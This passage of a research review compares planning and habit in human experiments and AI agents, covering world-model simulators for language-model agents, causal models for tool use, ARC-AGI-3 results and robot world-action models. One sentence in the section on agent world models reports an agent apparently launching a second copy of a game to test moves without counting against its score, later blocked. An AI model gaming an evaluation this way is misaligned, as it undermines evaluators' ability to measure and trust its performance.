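The two theories differ most clearly in their predictions about stakes. Kool and colleagues tested this with a task in which planning increases reward. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the planets' rewards drift over time. After a good reward on the red planet, a planner knows which ship to take from either pair, whereas a model-free learner has raised its value estimate only for the ship it took. In an earlier experiment with 184 people, those who planned more also earned more reward (correlation 0.55).

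People planned more on trials where the rewards were five times as large, but the same increase had no effect in the original two-step task. These results fit the theory that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes, but not the uncertainty theory, because larger rewards don't make either system's predictions more accurate. The lack of an effect in the original task also shows that people don't simply plan more whenever more money is at stake.

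People also seem to learn from experience whether planning is worthwhile. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, gave 140 people the spaceship task. For the first 125 trials, the pair of ships usually changed from one trial to the next for one group, so they often had to apply what they had learned with one pair to the other. The other group usually saw the same pair again, so repeating a successful choice was enough. Both groups then did 125 more trials in which the pair changed half the time. The group used to frequent changes planned more, although the difference was modest (0.4 standard deviations).

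This supports the cost-benefit theory, but less decisively than the stakes experiment. Under the uncertainty theory, frequent switches between pairs would also favour planning at first, because the model-free values for the pair not in use become outdated. That theory less easily explains why the groups still differed once they faced the same conditions.

Other evidence fits both theories. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's choices in the two-step task showed almost no sign of planning on trials where they also had to remember numbers. Either the memory task made planning less accurate, or it meant that giving planning the attention it needs took more effort.

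The predicted shift from planning to habit with training assumes that the learner already has a usable model of the task. Participants in Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' study planned more after practice, because they first had to discover how the task worked. Deciding whether to plan can also take effort, and a detailed calculation could use up the effort the decision was meant to save. Kool and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain uses a model-free process to learn from experience roughly how much reward each system brings in a given task.

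### Applying the results to artificial agents

Whether more planning is worthwhile depends on its benefit and the resources it uses, for machines as well as people, but the resources differ. Planning competes with other tasks for a person's attention, whereas an artificial agent can often plan more if it has more hardware or time. The 61:39 mixture in the two-step task is therefore no guide to how an engineer should divide an agent's computation. The mixture was not necessarily the best strategy for people either, since a pure planner would have earned no more than a model-free learner.

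People's speed of learning is also weak evidence for model-based methods, because participants arrive with a lifetime of knowledge. In Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, a short explanation had more effect than 900 trials of practice. Agents that learn from scratch get no such explanation. EMPA approached human efficiency in simple video games, but its designers had given it objects and possible types of rule to start with.

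The behavioural tests are useful for studying machines, but passing them doesn't show how an agent was trained, because a recurrent network trained only with model-free methods can learn to choose as a planner would.

These experiments also reveal little about causal knowledge beyond the effects of the subject's own actions. A rat learns what a lever does by pressing it, and a planner in the two-step task needs only a transition table. Testing for broader causal knowledge would require a task like the lamp and the lever, where the subject first watches two events occur together and then predicts what happens when somebody produces just one of them.

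## Language-model agents and robots

An agent built on a language model, like a volunteer in a psychology experiment, starts each new task with much knowledge from elsewhere. Its developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. They then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as fixing software. This second stage is largely model-free, because it only makes the agent more likely to repeat what it wrote and did in successful attempts. Yet before acting, the trained agent can predict in writing what an action will do and choose another if the predicted result is bad, as a planner would.

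Zhu explains how predicting text can teach a network several kinds of knowledge. In a record of somebody working at a command line, the person's commands alternate with the computer's replies. The network has to learn a policy to predict the next command, and the dynamics to predict the reply. If a text describes the situation before and after an action and only then names the action, the network practises *inverse dynamics*, which means working out an action from its result. One network with one training objective can learn all of these, so it fits neither the model-based nor the model-free category.

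A language model may still learn only predictive relationships. Records from the hospital that mostly treated its sickest patients would mislead a language model as easily as a planner. But text also describes experiments and explains how to run them. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned how to experiment from recordings of an expert, and a language model could learn the same thing from text.

### Training a language model to simulate environments

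The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two language models trained specifically to predict how computer environments respond to actions. Their training data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment: command lines, software projects, web search, other software tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Given the history and the latest action, each model generates a long chain of reasoning and then predicts the environment's response. In one case, the model inferred that a web server had never started because a program was missing. A request to the server would therefore return nothing, and the next program in the chain would fail because it had no input.

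To measure accuracy, the team used recordings of five leading language models at work and had another language model compare each predicted reply with the real one. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 before this training and 58.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The smaller model improved from 47.7 to 56.4. Web search was the hardest environment to predict, and no model scored above 38 on it.

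An imperfect simulator can still be useful for training. The team trained agents inside the larger model using reinforcement learning, much as Dreamer 4 was trained in its model of Minecraft, and then tested them in real environments. In some experiments, the team also instructed the simulator to make the practice harder, for example by returning errors or incomplete results.

| Test | Before practice | After ordinary simulation | After simulation with added difficulties |
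|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 65.4 | 69.7 | – |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | 47.9 | 55.0 | – |
| Tool Decathlon (using many applications) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (long tasks with tools) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | – | 50.3 |

The simulator's quality mattered. When a general-purpose Qwen model played the environment instead, the agent reached only 66.7 on Claw-Eval and 47.8 on QwenClawBench.

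On WideSearch, practice in the simulator also beat practice with a live search engine, which raised the score to only 45.6. But agents faced different problems in the two settings. The simulated search engine was designed to leave full answers out of its result summaries, so agents learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The live engine's summaries often contained enough, and agents that practised with it went from 2.5 pages to 1.5. The simulated facts were also fictional, so agents couldn't answer from memory. The experiment shows the value of being able to design the practice environment, but not that agents learn more from a learned model than from a real environment with equally demanding tasks.

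#### Prediction as preparation for acting

The Qwen Team also tried world modelling as a warm-up. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 35 billion parameters only to predict environments' replies, then tested it as an agent without further training. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 64.5 to 67.9 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. It also gained between 9.0 and 11.3 points on three benchmarks from areas the warm-up had not covered.

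This resembles the result in Procgen, where learning a model helped a Q-learner that never planned with it, but here the agent may also be planning more accurately. When it explicitly predicted a reply before acting, its accuracy was 69.9% before the warm-up and 78.3% afterwards. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the warm-up, the agent wrongly predicted that changing the server's routing would be enough, and it tried variations until it ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before checking the routing, so it added the addresses to the list of known recipients, which worked.

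The team compared the agent only with itself before the warm-up. Comparing it with a second agent given the same amount of reinforcement learning on other reasoning problems would show how much of the gain came from learning about environments rather than from extra practice at reasoning.

#### Are the simulator's predictions causal?

These models take actions as input, so they can at least represent what an action does, but whether they get its effects right depends on the records. Suppose a user tells an agent that a disk is failing, and the agent runs a repair command. The failing disk is a confounder because it leads to both the command and the disk errors. If the record contains the command and the computer's replies but not the user's message, a model could learn that disk errors tend to follow this command, and would then predict errors when somebody runs it on a healthy machine.

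A full description of the machine's starting state would remove the problem, and the Qwen Team found that practice in the simulator was less effective without a detailed description. But parts of the state can also be hidden later. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file changes a computer's state but may produce no informative output. The team's accuracy test can't rule out confounding, because it covers only actions that the recorded agents chose to take. Better, though indirect, evidence is that agents that practised in the simulator improved in real environments, so the simulator must have predicted many effects well enough for them to learn from.

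### Causal models for agents that use tools

Song and Cai address this kind of confounding in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. Their method, Causal Compose, treats a system such as an online shop as a set of modules, for example payment and shipping. It records how the other modules respond after an action in one module, and builds a causal graph from the responses that recur in the same direction and after the same delay. Before the agent acts, the method checks the graph for missing prerequisites and predicts the effects on other modules. If it finds a conflict, the agent revises the action. After the action, the method compares the prediction with the result.

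The researchers tested the method on τ-bench, where an agent uses software tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline, and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

| Success rate | Shop | Airline | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1% | 18.2% | 41.8% |
| Model that predicts recorded sequences | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| True causal graph | 52.4% | 23.8% | 42.5% |
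| Causal Compose | 54.9% | 39.1% | 49.6% |

The purely predictive model did worse than no model in two of the three settings. The true causal graph helped a lot in the shop, where the links between tools determine which actions are valid, but hardly at all in the household tasks. Causal Compose outperformed even the true graph. Much of its advantage probably comes from checking and correcting the agent's actions, since it can't have had better causal information than the true graph.

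How the agent receives causal information also matters. In a further test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal without changing the graph raised success from 45% to 75% with the true graph, and from 45% to 60% with a graph the method had discovered. Song and Cai conclude that in dialogue and stories, causal knowledge helps when the agent can see how it bears on the next decision. Similarly, people in the two-step task had learned which screen to expect but didn't use this knowledge to choose. Song and Cai describe their agent results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings, except where they give confidence intervals.

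Causal Compose is meant to predict the effects of interventions, but its evidence doesn't always justify a causal conclusion. Suppose an agent updates payments every evening, shortly before the warehouse sends out the day's parcels. Shipping then changes in the same direction and after the same delay following each update, even though the warehouse works to a timetable and ignores the updates. To find out whether the updates affect shipping, the agent would have to make some of them in the morning. Song and Cai prove that, given enough trials in which actions and responses can both be detected, the method will probably find every true link. They don't prove that it will exclude false ones, and the rule in their proof keeps a link after a single successful check.

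In their simulations, increasing the influence of a hidden confounder raised the predictive model's average squared error after an intervention from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed at 0.04. The true graph's advantage was smaller when the agent could observe a good proxy for the confounder.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether an agent can work out an environment's rules. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no instructions or stated goal. The agent must discover what it controls, what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply what it has learned over several levels. Unlike EMPA, the agent gets no list of objects or possible kinds of rule.

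The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by first-time human players. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it. Every action an agent uses to experiment counts against its score, so the benchmark tests sample efficiency in new environments rather than the ability to succeed without any practice.

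Scores rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on games the organisers don't publish, the best frontier model scored 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the program that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with an adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. Faisal (2026) also stresses this difference in setup in *ARC Prize 2026*.

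#### What the adapted setup changed

The adapted harness gives the model a better memory without changing its weights or giving it any information about the games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of cutting it off, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

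This makes sense if the model's knowledge of a game exists only in its working memory. Like the recurrent agents that inferred new causal graphs with frozen weights, a language model learns the rules of a game without changing its weights, so deleting its reasoning deletes much of what it has learned. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the adapted harness, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. The remaining gap between the two setups therefore reflects how well a model keeps notes more than whether it can discover rules.

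Astra's notes look like a world model. Astra invented a shorthand for recording the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the order of its planned moves. In one game, a single line gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Neither notes nor probes can prove on their own that an agent relies on the information they reveal. Scores fall when a harness discards the model's reasoning, which is stronger evidence that the model uses it.

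#### Writing the rules as code

Some agents turn their theory of a game into a working program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' system, Schema, has a language model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write a program for how they change, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to search for a winning plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result.

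However, an agent that can learn a game's rules might not need to write them as code. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this with four versions of one agent. The first kept a description of the game in ordinary text. The other three also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. Two of the three were regularly prompted to simplify the program, and one of those two also had tools for checking it. These tools replayed all the agent's past actions in the program and required it to reproduce every recorded grid exactly.

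| Language model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Having to maintain a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The checked version always scored highest, but its lead over plain text shrank to about 2 points with the strongest language model, and it used far more computation. Using a better language model with more reasoning effort made a bigger difference than any of these methods. Each version played each game only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The text version could also write short scripts, so the experiment compares ways of storing a model of the game,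 not agents with and without code.

When Rodionov repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the checked version scored about 99%. At the highest reasoning effort, the text version also completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The same model had scored 13.3% on these games with the standard harness. The model might have seen the public games in training, but that alone can't explain the difference between setups. Most of the improvement seems to come from persistent files, the ability to run code and a continuous memory, whether or not the agent writes its theory as a program.

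Entries in the official competition work in similar ways, but must run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests hypotheses with short runs of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. One version used weights from earlier reinforcement learning, so it had model-free training before it learned each game's rules through play. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. Its earlier entry, which took the first milestone prize according to ARC Prize (2026), used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. Rodionov also mentions an approach closer to traditional planning, which explores by recording a graph of states and transitions.

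#### What kind of model do these agents learn?

The agents choose their own actions and the games are deterministic, so confounding is much less of a problem than in records of other people's decisions. If an agent's program describes the rules correctly, it predicts the effects of interventions. But a program can reproduce the whole history and still be wrong. In the building with the lamp and the lever, programs describing either wiring would pass a replay test until the agent pressed the switch. To find out which program is right, an agent has to choose an action for which they predict different results, and the scoring rewards it for doing this in as few actions as possible.

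An agent with a perfect simulator would not need to run experiments. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, an agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. The later setup blocks this.

ARC Prize cautions that the games are closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world. An agent that learns their rules efficiently hasn't shown that it could do the same when outcomes are random, when most of what it sees is irrelevant, or when hidden factors influence its data.

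### Robots that predict what they will see

Many current robot systems use *vision-language-action* policies, which map camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. These policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations and have no separate model of the dynamics. *World-action models* learn to predict future observations as well as actions.

LingBot-VA, the robot system in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, is a world-action model built on a pretrained video generator. It first predicts the next few frames of video from what the robot has seen and done. A smaller part of the network then uses inverse dynamics to infer the movements that would lead from the current view to the predicted one, four per frame. After the robot moves, the system adds real camera images to its history, so errors in the predicted video don't accumulate.

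This division lets the system use ordinary video, which is plentiful, to learn how scenes change, and robot demonstrations to learn which movements produce those changes. The drawback is that generating video is slow. LingBot-VA reduces the delay by using a movement network trained to work from unfinished, noisy frames, and by computing the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones.

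In reported experiments, LingBot-VA outperforms π0.5, a leading vision-language-action policy, especially on long or precise tasks. It also needs fewer demonstrations and generalises well to new scenes and arrangements of objects. These results are encouraging evidence for procedural generalisation, but weaker evidence that predicting the future helps, because the two systems also differ in their networks and pretraining. A network trained on a lot of video might handle new scenes better even if it never predicted a frame while acting.

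The word "causal" in the title of the LingBot-VA paper refers to time order, not to interventions. A planner predicts the outcome of each of several possible actions, whereas LingBot-VA predicts what will happen next before it has chosen an action, so its prediction depends partly on what a demonstrator would probably do.

Suppose a motion sensor opens a door in every demonstration as the robot's arm reaches for the handle. The network will predict a video in which the door opens, and infer that the arm should reach. If somebody switches the sensor off, the arm will reach and the door will stay shut. The next camera image will show the failure, but the demonstrations contain no example of pulling the handle.

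Language models can also plan for robots at a higher level, by deciding which steps a task requires. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 in a preview of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. These scores compare language models with one another, so they can't show whether a world model helps a robot. Researchers could run a controlled test by training two policies from the same network on the same demonstrations, with video prediction for only one, and then changing something physical, such as the weight of an object or the sensor on the door.
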